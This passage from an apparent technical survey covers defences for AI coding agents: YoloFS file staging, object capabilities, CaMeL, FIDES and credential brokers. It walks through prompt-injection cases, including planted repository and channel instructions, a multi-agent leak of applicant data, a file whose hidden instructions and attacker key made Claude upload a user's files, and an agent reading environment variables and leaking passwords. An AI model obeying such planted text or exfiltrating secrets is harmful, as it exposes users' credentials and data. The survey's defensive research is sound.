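YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command by adding a marker to the journal. If a later command changes a staged file again, YoloFS makes a new copy and keeps the old one. The agent receives a summary of what each command created, changed or deleted, and it can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. Going back doesn't erase the later history, so the agent can still restore the state it abandoned, and the user can inspect both versions.

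Undoing changes doesn't help when an agent has read a secret, so YoloFS can also stop an access before it happens. The user can give any file or folder one of five settings:

- `allow` permits reading and writing.
- `read-only` permits reading but not writing.
- `write-ask` permits reading but asks the user before writing.
- `ask` asks before either.
- `deny` blocks both.

A file without its own setting inherits the setting of the nearest folder above it that has one. A user can therefore block access to a folder but allow access to one of its subfolders, as in Codex profiles.

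When a command reaches a path set to `ask`, YoloFS pauses it and shows the user the path, the operation and the program's name. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS refuses access. The user can decide for that request only or save a rule, and can tighten or relax any rule while the agent is working. Zhong and colleagues call this progressive permission. The agent can't answer the requests or change the rules.

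In one YoloFS example, an agent builds a project containing a malicious package. The package runs a script that tries to read the user's login key and alter other files. An ordinary approval prompt would show only the harmless-looking build command. With YoloFS, the user sees a request to read the key and refuses it. The agent learns about the refusal and the changes to other files, goes back to the snapshot from before the build, and tries a different package.

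In the parser job, YoloFS would allow access to `.env` by default, because it doesn't ask about files in the project. The developer could set the file to `ask`, then approve a request from the test program and refuse one from a command that prints the file. As before, the agent could still get the password by editing the test code. Saving the approval would weaken the protection further, because YoloFS attaches rules to paths, so every program could then read the file.

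### Tests of YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues first tested whether an agent would notice and undo damage from a command that looked routine. They created 11 small projects with commands for jobs such as checking code or installing software. Each command also did something destructive, like deleting source files or overwriting settings. In three projects, the agent could find the destructive step by reading a single script. In the others, it had to follow one or more further scripts, or the step was in a compiled program without source code.

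Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with YoloFS, undid the harmful changes in 8 of the 11 projects without being told to look for damage. In one, it saw that a code checker had deleted two files, judged this unusual, and returned to the previous snapshot.

In the other three, Claude accepted the changes as part of the job. For example, it noticed that a deployment script had deleted the original source folder but considered this normal. YoloFS had still held back the changes, so a user could have rejected them. The test didn't include people reviewing the results, so it is less certain that a user would have done so.

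Without YoloFS, Claude Code and Copilot each failed to prevent the damage in 10 of the 11 projects and asked the user before proceeding in the other. Codex asked in all 11 whether it could run the command outside its sandbox, but its requests left out the hidden effects. Gemini CLI failed in nine and couldn't run the command in the other two.

These results suggest that agents can correct some of their own mistakes when they see what a command has done. But the evidence is limited because each project had only 10 to 41 lines of code. A missing file is easy to notice in a project that small, but a large build can change thousands of files.

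The second test measured interruptions during 112 routine tasks, such as copying, deleting or searching for a file. Some of the files were outside the project, and some tasks involved symbolic links.

| | Tasks completed | Times the user had to act, per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

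YoloFS cut interruptions by more than half without reducing Claude Code's success rate. Most of the reduction came from work inside the project, where YoloFS never prompted the user and Claude Code alone did so 0.8 times per task. For files outside the project, the difference was small, with 0.9 prompts per task for YoloFS and 1.1 for Claude Code alone.

Codex did just as well on both measures with an ordinary sandbox. Claude Code asked about most shell commands, so Zhong and colleagues probably tested it with its own sandbox off, which is the default. The results therefore don't show whether YoloFS would interrupt people less than Claude Code's sandbox does. An automated script answered all the prompts, choosing to allow the action and not be asked again whenever it could. The test counted interruptions, but it didn't measure whether people would make better decisions when they see a file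 path instead of a command.

YoloFS read and wrote large files about as fast as Linux's standard file system. In a longer test that involved building the Linux kernel and applying a series of changes, the main delay it added was the 3.5 seconds it took to commit more than 100,000 files at the end.

YoloFS can stage only file changes. If the parser tests alter a record in the company's database, or the agent sends a message to a colleague, discarding the session's file changes doesn't reverse either. Zhong and colleagues suggest that databases and online services could offer similar controls by showing what an agent has changed, making changes reversible where possible, and requesting approval before making any that can't be reversed.

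## The case for granting authority piece by piece

Sandboxes and YoloFS attach limits to processes and paths. In the parser job, a program allowed to open `.env` can therefore do so for any reason, whether to run a test or to follow an instruction planted in the repository. Supporters of object capabilities would give a program each right separately and have it use a specific right for each action. Their argument grew out of an accident with a compiler.

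### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, lost its billing records in about 1977. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system folder called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in SYSX, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to files in that folder, which also held the billing records. A user gave the compiler the name of the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

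Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and had no way to indicate which one it was using. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler access to the SYSX folder. Checking for the billing file's name would not have fixed this, since SYSX contained other sensitive files and some users might have had good reason to write there. Tymshare added a way for programs to switch between the two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

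Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) predicts that AI agents will create confusable deputies "at superhuman rates". A coding agent has the developer's authority and reads text from strangers. Anything it reads can influence what it does next, so it may be easier to confuse than Tymshare's compiler, which took only a file name from the user.

### Access lists and capabilities

Tymshare's system used a form of access list, which records who may use each resource. When a program requests a file by name, the system checks whether the requester has permission to use it. The name and the permission can therefore come from different sources. In this case, the user supplied the name of the billing file and the compiler supplied the permission.

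With an object capability, the request itself includes the right to access the resource. In Hardy's solution, the compiler holds one capability for the statistics file, and the user supplies another for the debugging file. A user who can't write to the billing file has no capability for that file to give the compiler.

An open file descriptor works similarly. When a program opens a file, the operating system checks the program's permission and returns a number that stands for the open file. The program reads or writes using that number, and it can pass the open file to another program. A program can't gain access by guessing numbers. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides, applies this to the compiler. A small launcher program with little authority opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler. If the launcher has only the user's rights, it can't open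 the billing file, and the compiler never receives a file name that could cause it to open the wrong file.

In the access matrix that Lampson described in 1971, a table of rights like the one for the parser job, an access list is a column showing everyone who may use one resource, and a list of capabilities is a row showing everything one program may use. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that treating the two as different ways of storing the same matrix hides important differences, because the matrix doesn't show how rights change or how programs refer to resources. In practice, access lists also name user accounts, whereas capabilities belong to individual running programs. The agent and the test program in the parser job run under the same account, so an ordinary access list gives them the same rights. A capability system could give the agent access to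 the parser code but reserve the `.env` file for the test program.

That would match the matrix for the parser job, but the agent could still get the password by editing the test code.

### Revocation and confinement

Miller and colleagues show that access granted through a capability can be ended, though they accept that only the holder can give up the capability itself. This bears on two common objections to capabilities, that nobody can take one back and that nobody can stop it from spreading. Suppose a test program should have access to a database for ten minutes. The harness creates a forwarder, a small program that passes requests on to the database, and gives the test program a capability for the forwarder only. The harness keeps a second capability that switches the forwarder off. When the harness uses it, the test program loses access, and so does any other program it passed its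 capability to. Redell described this method in 1974, and working systems later used it.

The objection about spreading goes back to a 1984 argument by Boebert. In it, a computer has a secret level and a public level. Secret programs may read public memory but must not write to it, since that would leak secrets. A public program holds a capability to write to public memory and stores a copy of it there. A secret program can then read the capability and use it to write secrets where public programs can see them.

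Miller and colleagues reply that this works only if programs can copy capabilities like ordinary data. Most capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, so permission to read data doesn't include permission to collect capabilities. A program can also pass capabilities only to programs it can already reach, so a group of programs with no outside connections can't gain new capabilities by passing around the ones they have. Miller and Shapiro add in *Paradigm Regained* that earlier proofs of what capabilities can't do considered only how access rights are arranged, not what programs such as the forwarder do with them.

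The reply doesn't apply to API keys. A key works for anyone who has it, so it resembles what Miller and colleagues call a password capability. An agent that has read a key can repeat it in a web request or a pull request, much as the programs in Boebert's example pass on a capability by copying it.

Critics doubted that the replies would work outside research. In a mailing-list discussion of *Capability Myths Demolished*, Jerry Leichter complained that the paper answers each limitation with a new extension to the model (quoted in Frantz, 2015). Gutmann (2015) objected in the same discussion that anyone can "demolish" myths with carefully chosen examples and solutions that need not work in practice. His objection is unfair to the forwarder and to the separation of capabilities from data, since the KeyKOS and EROS operating systems had both. But today's coding agents run on systems like Unix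 and Windows, which kept access lists for their files, and Hardy warned that adding capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes combined the disadvantages of both.

### Attacks that capabilities don't prevent

In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk used a small formal programming language to prove that capabilities prevent some confused deputy attacks but not all. In the remaining cases, the attacker influences which resource the deputy uses without naming it. For example, a caller might supply a number that the deputy uses to choose which of its own files to overwrite. The caller hands over no file name or capability that the system could refuse.

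Rajani and colleagues found restrictions on programs under which capabilities prevent every such attack, but those restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. They could guarantee the same protection with fewer restrictions by tracking where each value came from.

Prompt injection has a similar structure. The planted lines in the parser repository are meant to persuade the agent to use rights it already has, and they give it no new ones. To prevent this, a system needs some record of which data influenced the agent's choice.

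### One task in CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", which keeps such a record. Its "capabilities" are labels on values that record where a piece of data came from and who may receive it. Unlike an object capability, a labelled value doesn't give the program holding it the right to do anything.

CaMeL uses two models, an arrangement that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The privileged model receives the user's request and selects which tools to use, but is never given untrusted data. A quarantined model, which can't use tools, processes that data instead.

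Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a short plan that shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a team's general channel and tell Bob about a meeting at 3pm. From this request alone, the privileged model writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program has three steps:

1. Read the messages in the channel.
2. Ask the quarantined model to extract Bob's email address.
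3. Send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a model, runs the program. It fetches the messages and stores them with a label listing their source and permitted readers. The privileged model doesn't see the messages.

Suppose someone posts a message in the channel with a false address for Bob and an instruction to forward the team's files. The quarantined model may accept the address and try to follow the instruction, but it has no tool for forwarding files, and the program accepts only an email address from it. The worst it can do is return the false address, which the interpreter labels as untrusted because it came from the untrusted channel messages.

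Before the third step, the interpreter runs the policy for the messaging tool. Each policy is a short Python function that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call. If the policy requires the recipient's address to come from a trusted source, it refuses this call. The text "Meeting at 3pm" is not a problem, because the privileged model wrote it from the user's request.

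Separating the models protects the choice of actions, and the labels protect the data used in those actions. But the policy would also block Bob's real address if it came from the channel, because a label records where a value came from, not whether it is correct. The user would then have to supply the address, or the organisation would have to loosen the policy.

### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

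*AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark that the Progent and SEAgent teams also used, has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests. In the latest version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The first version reported 67%, a figure that Tallam and Miller (2025) still use in *Operationalizing CaMeL*.

Other teams have found a larger drop in task completion with smaller models. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested defences on three of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, using fixed attacks and attacks it generated. Without a defence, GPT-4o-mini completed 66.7% of the tasks, and 58.6% of the fixed attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, it completed 26.3%, but no attack of either kind succeeded. The newer GPT-5.4-mini completed 52.6% of tasks with CaMeL, and 1.8% of attacks succeeded.

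Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on all 97 tasks, without any attacks. It completed 49. In 22 others, the plans failed to do what the user wanted under both CaMeL and the team's extension of it. Both systems blocked another 17 tasks, all legitimate. The team didn't run Haiku without CaMeL, so their results don't show how many more tasks it would have completed without the defence.

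CaMeL is demanding because the privileged model has to write a working program before it sees any data. An ordinary agent can read a tool's output and change its approach if something went wrong. This difference probably explains much of the variation between models, and it suggests that models will handle CaMeL better as their planning improves.

### FIDES and the flow of information

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that also labels values but doesn't require a complete plan in advance. Each label records the data's integrity, which is either trusted or untrusted, and its confidentiality, which is the set of people who may read the data.

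When FIDES combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both are. Its permitted readers are those who may read both. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read *x*, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read *y*, then

readers(*xy*) = {Alice, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}.

Policies can impose two main rules. The first allows a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced it. The second allows data *a* to be sent only if everyone who receives it is permitted to read it (recipients ⊆ readers(*a*)). The second rule alone doesn't stop an attacker from directing the agent, but it limits what data the attacker can obtain.

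If a system applied these rules to an ordinary agent, reading one untrusted email would block many later actions. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted data out of the main model's prompt and shows the model a variable name instead. Costa and colleagues explain this with three requests:

- To send the latest three emails to a colleague on Slack, the main model passes on the variable without reading it.
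- To send a summary, it asks a separate model without tools to write one, and that summary also goes into a variable.
- To create a calendar event if an email asks for a meeting, the main model needs to know something about the emails. FIDES can limit the separate model's answer to yes or no.

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, too little to hold an attacker's instructions. An attacker could still use the answer to make the agent create an unwanted event, but not to make it do anything else.

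Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o and no policies, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With policies, no attacks succeeded against either. AgentDojo had counted a few as successful, but the team reviewed them and found, for example, that some of the calls had been blocked.

The zeros depend partly on how the team chose the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company that deploys FIDES won't have a list of the fields attackers will use, so its labels may be less accurate.

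The next table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o completed without attacks.

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES can complete many of the tasks that policies prevent an ordinary agent from completing, except in travel. Most travel tools were safe to use after reading untrusted data, so the policies didn't stop the ordinary agent from completing tasks there. GPT-4o also had trouble using FIDES's variables. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's travel score to 68%.

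A better model would not recover all of the lost tasks. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is what the policies are meant to prevent. Completion rates under attack are harder to interpret because, as *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out, some of AgentDojo's attacks overwrite information that the task requires. In one, the planted text replaces the contents of a bill that the agent is supposed to pay, so the agent could not complete the task under any defence.

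FIDES's guarantee also doesn't cover what an observer might learn from the agent's choice of tool calls. FIDES can guarantee explicit secrecy, which requires that if two versions of the stored data look the same to an outside observer, they still look the same after the same tool calls are run on each. But if the agent books a clinic only when a confidential file mentions an illness, the booking reveals that the file mentions one. Costa and colleagues consider a stricter guarantee impractical because it would block nearly every publicly visible action after the agent had used secret data.

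CaMeL can leak information in a similar way. Tallam and Miller give the example of a plan that repeats a harmless web request a secret number of times, so anyone who can count the requests learns the number.

### Checking a plan before it runs

Because CaMeL's privileged model writes its program first, other software can examine the whole program before any tool runs. CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues built on CaMeL, does this with a model checker, which searches every possible path through a system for one that breaks a rule.

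In the task about Bob, CaMeLoT turns the plan into a short series of states. It marks the address as untrusted because it will come from the quarantined model. One of its rules is

**AG**(call_send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted),

where **AG** means "in every state on every path". The third step breaks this rule, so CaMeLoT rejects the plan before anyone reads the channel. It then describes the failing path to the privileged model, which can try to write a better plan. CaMeL alone would find the problem only after the first two steps.

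CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about the order of actions and whether the agent finishes a job. In one example, an agent responding to computer attacks must get approval before it disconnects a machine, and must eventually resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. CaMeL's policies can't naturally express the ticket rule, because they apply to one call at a time and no single call breaks it.

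Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans for this example. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen most of the rules because CaMeL's policies can't express them, so the result shows what the extra rules can catch but gives little evidence of how often agents break them.

Checking a plan in advance can't replace checking each call. CaMeLoT fully reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies on the origin of data in AgentDojo. Others depend on facts that are unknown until the plan runs, such as who can currently open a shared file. CaMeLoT also ignores the conditions on branches and loops, so it may reject a safe plan because of a path that could never occur.

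### When CaMeL agents work together

Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that this applies to CaMeL.

In one example, three agents are each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent is asked to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. It requests the records from a database agent, has its own quarantined model summarise them, and asks a messaging agent to send the summary. An instruction planted in the database doesn't change the plan of the coordinating agent or the database agent, because neither agent's privileged model reads the records. But the coordinating agent includes the summary in its request to the messaging agent, whose privileged model treats the whole request as coming from its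 user. That model follows the planted instruction and adds a step to its plan, so the applicants' details go to an outside address as well as to Julie.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. Suppose one agent calls others as tools, and users can ask for any simple sequence of calls. If even one tool returns untrusted data, some request will let that data influence an agent's plan.

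Multi-CaMeL splits each request between agents into two parts. It sends the written instruction to the receiving agent's privileged model and passes anything that came from a tool separately, as labelled data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output.

They tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. On average across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The benefit varied greatly by model because, without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. The team warns that GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable to attackers who adapt, and these tests don't measure how much CaMeL would protect it from such attackers.

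On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, CaMeL reduced completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered completion by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 for those two. CaMeL was tested without any policies on tool calls, so these reductions come entirely from separating plans from data. Policies would probably reduce completion further.

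### Capabilities and sandboxes compared

Object capabilities and CaMeL's labels need separate columns in a comparison with sandboxes because they control different things.

| | Object capabilities | Value labels (CaMeL, FIDES) | Sandboxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of control | one program's right to one resource | one tool call and the values in it | a process and everything it starts |
| Knowledge of where data came from | none | a label on each value | none |
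| Fit with arbitrary shell commands | poor, since most programs open files by name | poor, since plans need predictable output | good |
| Revocation | switch off a forwarder | change the policy before the next call | often requires a restart |
| Cost in completed tasks | no results on AgentDojo | 7 points for CaMeL in its own paper, more in other tests | low on routine file tasks, but some builds and tests fail |

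The evidence doesn't allow a precise comparison of how much restrictions hinder agents' work. Codex completed all of Zhong and colleagues' routine file tasks with its sandbox, but those tasks were simpler than AgentDojo's and involved no attacks.

Revocation is also more complicated in practice than in the table. Once a launcher has passed an open file to another program, it can't take the file back. It could instead pass a pipe, a channel between two programs, and relay the file's contents through it until access should end. This works like Miller and colleagues' forwarder, but programs can't jump to different places in a pipe as they can in a file. None of the three approaches can recover data that a program has already sent out.

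For coding agents, the biggest difference is how well each approach handles shell commands. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the exact format of each tool's output to its description, because the privileged model writes code to process that output before seeing it. They consider this a modest, one-time job for a fixed set of tools. It would be much harder for a shell, which can run any program and return output in any format.

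In the parser job, the right fix depends on the code and on which tests fail, but CaMeL's privileged model shouldn't read either because the repository contains planted instructions. The quarantined model could write the fix and the interpreter could save it. But running the tests would then execute code written by a model that had read the planted instructions. CaMeL can decide whether to start the test program, but a sandbox, not CaMeL, controls which files that program opens.

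### Using both

Tallam and Miller argue that CaMeL complements sandboxing. A sandbox can contain malicious code, but it can't prevent misuse of the actions it permits. If an agent may send email, planted text can lead it to send confidential data to an outsider in a plausible message. The sandbox lets the message through because connections to the mail server are permitted. CaMeL can block it because it tracks where the contents came from and who may read them.

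Tallam and Miller work for a security company, and they base some of their other claims on internal tests they don't describe. This argument doesn't depend on those tests, because it follows from the information available to each control.

Sandboxes also protect against harmful instructions in the user's own request, which CaMeL treats as trusted. In Anthropic's exercise with the tricked employee, CaMeL's privileged model would have treated stealing the credentials as part of the job. A sandbox without those credentials would have prevented the theft. Tallam and Miller suggest screening the user's first message, but a screen can miss an instruction that looks like ordinary work.

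Even together, the sandbox and CaMeL can fail to track a secret. Suppose the test program in the parser job reads `.env` inside the sandbox and writes the password to a log in the project folder. The agent then reads the log. The sandbox allows this because the log is in the project, and CaMeL would label the contents as coming from the log, with no record that part of them came from `.env`. To label the contents correctly, the system would have to follow data through the test program, as Tether is designed to do.

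## The case for keeping credentials out of the agent's reach

If the test program had never received the database password, nobody would need to trace the password through it. Some engineers therefore keep secrets outside the agent's environment and have a separate service, a credential broker, use them on the agent's behalf. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* says that code written by an agent can use any files, credentials and network connections available in its environment. A filter has to anticipate every way such code might read or send a secret, which is unnecessary if the secret isn't in the environment.

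### Where secrets sit

An agent may find secrets in files, environment variables, tool settings or its own prompt. The guidance for many agent frameworks is to keep API keys in unencrypted environment variables, according to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026). *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that an audit of healthcare agents found credentials in the start-up files of command-line shells, in configuration files that every account on the machine could read, and in `.env` files in the agents' working folders.

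A rule covering one of these places leaves the others open. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, read all of the computer's environment variables instead, and leaked live passwords. The same could happen in the parser job if the developer writes a path rule for `.env` but the terminal has already loaded the password into an environment variable.

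Secrets can also be copied to places that a rule protecting the original doesn't cover. When a user pastes an API key into a chat, copies can end up in the conversation history, logs, the agent's memory, the code it writes and error messages, as Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) explain in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, measured how often this happens in skills, which are downloadable folders of instructions and scripts for particular tasks. They took 17,022 skills from an online marketplace, ran the 3,156 that looked suspicious with fake credentials, and reviewed the results by hand. They found that 520 skills (3.1%) exposed credentials. Attackers had written 83 of these on purpose. The other 437 were the result of developers' mistakes:

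| How the skill exposed the credential | Issues | Skills affected |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, such as debugging messages | 1,007 | 352 |
| Written into code, documentation or settings | 249 | 107 |
| Passed in a command line or web address | 110 | 77 |
| Left in temporary files or command history | 5 | 5 |

Printed output accounts for 73.5% of the issues found in the skills, some of which had more than one. The share is this high because a harness adds a script's output to the model's prompt. A developer might print a login token while testing a script and forget to remove the line. That does little harm on the developer's own screen, but when an agent runs the script, the token ends up in the prompt. A rule that stopped the script from reading the token would have broken the skill, because the script needed the token for its work. Many of these exposures only put a credential in the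 model's prompt, and an attacker would still need a way to get it out.

### Why nobody can undo a disclosure

A backup can restore a damaged file, but it can't undo the leak of a secret. Reading a secret doesn't change the original, so a leak may leave no sign, and the owner has no way to find every copy. After Chen and colleagues reported the leaks, developers removed the credentials from their repositories, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 forks, which are independent copies that other people had made.

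Approval at a later step doesn't help, as with the pull request review in the parser job. In an example from OpenAI, a person can refuse to send an agent's draft reply, but the agent has already read the customer records.

The owner of a leaked key can cancel and replace it, which makes every copy useless, but the owner has to learn about the leak first. Silverlock points out that keys for automated services often last a long time, so a key that an agent needed for a few minutes can stay usable in a log well after the task ends. Cancelling a key may also fail to end the attacker's access. In an early version of Anthropic's hosted agent service, an attacker who obtained its tokens could have used them to start new, unrestricted sessions, according to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*.

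### How a credential broker works

Anthropic's deployment guide recommends a proxy that runs outside the agent's sandbox. The agent sends a request without a credential. The proxy can check the destination against a list, and it adds the credential and forwards the request. The agent gets the result without seeing the credential.

Many programs won't start without a key, so some brokers give them a placeholder, as Claude Code's `mask` setting does. Before its agents start, the software company Harness (2026) looks for environment variables whose names suggest a secret, moves the real values to a store that only the broker's account can read, and leaves a unique placeholder for each. The broker substitutes the real key only in requests to the host that key is for.

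The company tested this by repeating an attack that had extracted 709 environment variables, including live database passwords. On the company's own system, the same step returned 33 variables, none of them a usable credential. Sending a captured placeholder to a different host also failed. This is a vendor's test of its own product. A secret stored in a variable with an unusual name would presumably remain in the environment.

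Anthropic's hosted service has a similar feature. In the early version, code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials, so planted text only had to get Claude to read its own environment. Developers can now put keys in a vault, and Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* explains how to limit each key to certain hosts and to the header or body of a request. By default, the proxy substitutes the key in both. Most services expect a key in the header. The body is riskier because it often contains text that the agent is working on. If an agent included the placeholder in a public comment, the proxy could replace it with the real key and publish it.

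Placeholders don't work for every program. Some check the format of a key when they start and may reject the placeholder. Others use the key to compute a signature instead of sending it, and a signature made from a placeholder is invalid. A program may also use a stored secret to request a temporary token. Anthropic's proxy changes only outgoing requests, so the real token comes back into the sandbox. Anthropic advises developers to request such tokens themselves and put them in the vault.

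A service may also repeat a key in its reply, such as in an error message that quotes the request. For some secrets, Docker's sandbox proxy searches replies for the key in several encodings and masks it, but Docker's *Manage credentials* warns that this can't guarantee secrecy. The proxy would miss a key that the service split between two fields.

For signatures, Docker uses an older tool called an SSH agent, an ordinary program that holds login keys on the user's computer. Code in the sandbox can use it to sign something but can't read or copy the keys.

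Kenney and colleagues, who work for Corvic, ran 16 checks on the company's credential vault, and all 16 passed. An authenticated request to GitHub succeeded, yet they found no key in the program's environment variables, the request headers it could see, or the file locations they searched. A request to a different service failed because the vault put the key in a header and the service expected it in the web address. Nothing leaked, but the failure shows that a broker needs the right settings for each service. The team didn't test what happens when a service redirects a request elsewhere or when an attacker controls an approved destination.

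A broker also stores many credentials in one place. Kenney and colleagues recount that in June 2024 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, disclosed unauthorised access to its customers' stored secrets and advised them to replace their credentials.

Coding agents are hard to separate from secrets completely. GitHub keeps the token for the AI model in a separate proxy, but GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) acknowledges a trade-off between security and usefulness, because coding requires broad access to compilers, scripts and the repository. The repository may also contain secrets. Anthropic warns that even read-only access to code can expose them, and suggests removing the files that contain them or copying only the source code the agent needs.

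In the parser job, the developer would have to remove the password from `.env`, and from the repository's history if it was ever committed. A small service outside the sandbox could then log in to the database and relay the test program's queries. The test program would no longer have the password, so the agent couldn't get it by editing the test code, as it still could with path rules, sandboxes or object capabilities.

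### Credentials for a single task

A broker can also issue temporary credentials. In OpenAI's August 2026 guide, when somebody gives an agent a task, the system creates a task token tied to that person and to the software running the agent. The token can also include what the task permits. The harness then exchanges the token for a short-lived credential for one resource and one action. In the parser job, one exchange might provide a credential that can only open a draft pull request in that repository. If the agent requested access to production, the organisation could refuse to issue the credential.

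Teams still need a way to revoke short-lived credentials early. A broker can stop issuing them, but OpenAI notes that those already issued work until they expire or someone revokes them. A team responding to an incident has to both end the task and revoke its credentials, because ending a task may not cancel a token that another service already holds, and revoking a credential doesn't stop work that is under way.

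A thief could also use a stolen token before it expires. Silverlock's design for Cloudflare addresses this by tying each token to a proof key, a second secret that the harness holds and the model never receives. The harness must prove it has the key with every request, so someone who copies only the token from a log can't use it.

The design uses an existing standard, DPoP, whose proof covers the web address and type of a request but not its contents. A proof for posting to a messaging service is therefore valid whether the message goes to a colleague or a stranger. This is one reason Silverlock has the harness freeze the full description of a request before checking it. The proof also doesn't protect against planted text that leads the model to make a request the policy allows, because the harness will supply the proof as usual.

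Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host computer's keychain, the operating system's protected store for passwords. Its virtual machine receives a separate token for each session, with fewer rights than the user has. Anthropic says this token can be revoked without affecting the user's own credentials. The token is a working credential rather than a placeholder, so code that stole it could use it, but only with that session's rights.

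### Egress control and two leaks at Anthropic

An egress proxy works only if the agent can't go around it. Anthropic describes a container with no network interface, which can connect only to a proxy on the host. The company Harness adds a firewall rule in the kernel that lets the agent's account connect only to the proxy, and it reports that eight different attempts to get around the proxy all failed. The rule also blocks the internal address where programs on a cloud machine can request new credentials. Without that block, an agent with no stored keys might obtain some there.

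Brokers depend on these limits too. According to Anthropic, if a developer lets its vault send a key to any host, only the network policy limits where the key can go.

The first of the two leaks happened in an exercise. In February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine instructions and tricked them into having Claude Code send out cloud credentials. Claude failed in 24 of 25 runs, but Anthropic used the same prompt each time, so the result doesn't show how often such tricks work in general. Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have followed the instructions too.

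Limits on the environment could have blocked the outgoing request or kept the credentials file out of Claude's reach. With a broker, the file would have held nothing worth stealing. But developers often have credentials on their laptops because their other tools use them. The developer would have to move those tools to the broker as well, or run the agent in a sandbox that excludes the file.

The prompt remained a risk after the exercise. When staff discussed it on Slack, someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read Slack and might follow the prompt. The company added a unique marker to the discussion to detect if an agent picked up the text.

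The second leak was the upload from Cowork, which someone outside Anthropic reported. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key, and Claude used that key to upload other files from the folder to the attacker's account. Anthropic's proxy allowed the upload because it went to an approved domain, Anthropic's own, which Cowork can't work without.

A broker wouldn't have prevented this leak, because the attacker supplied their own key. Anthropic had thought of its list of approved domains as a filter on destinations. It now regards each entry as a "capability grant" that gives the agent every function available at that domain. By approving its own domain, Anthropic had also allowed uploads to any customer's account.

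Anthropic's proxy now rejects an attacker's key because it checks for the virtual machine's session token. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because requests from Cowork look the same as any other customer's when they reach the servers. Docker's proxy might have stopped the leak differently, because it overwrites the login header on encrypted requests to the services it manages. The files would probably have gone to the user's own account.

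Checks like these require the proxy to decrypt traffic, which the proxy in Anthropic's sandbox doesn't do by default. It relies on the host name that the program gives, and Anthropic warns that code can sometimes use this to reach a host that isn't on the list. To let a proxy decrypt traffic, an administrator has to install a certificate that makes programs trust the proxy. Some programs also ignore proxy settings, so the administrator may need to redirect their traffic at the network level.

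### Misusing a key without seeing it

An agent that can't see a key may still misuse the access it gives. In the parser job, the relay would keep the password secret but forward any query the password allows. The agent could change the test code to delete every record, or to copy the data into a log and read it there.

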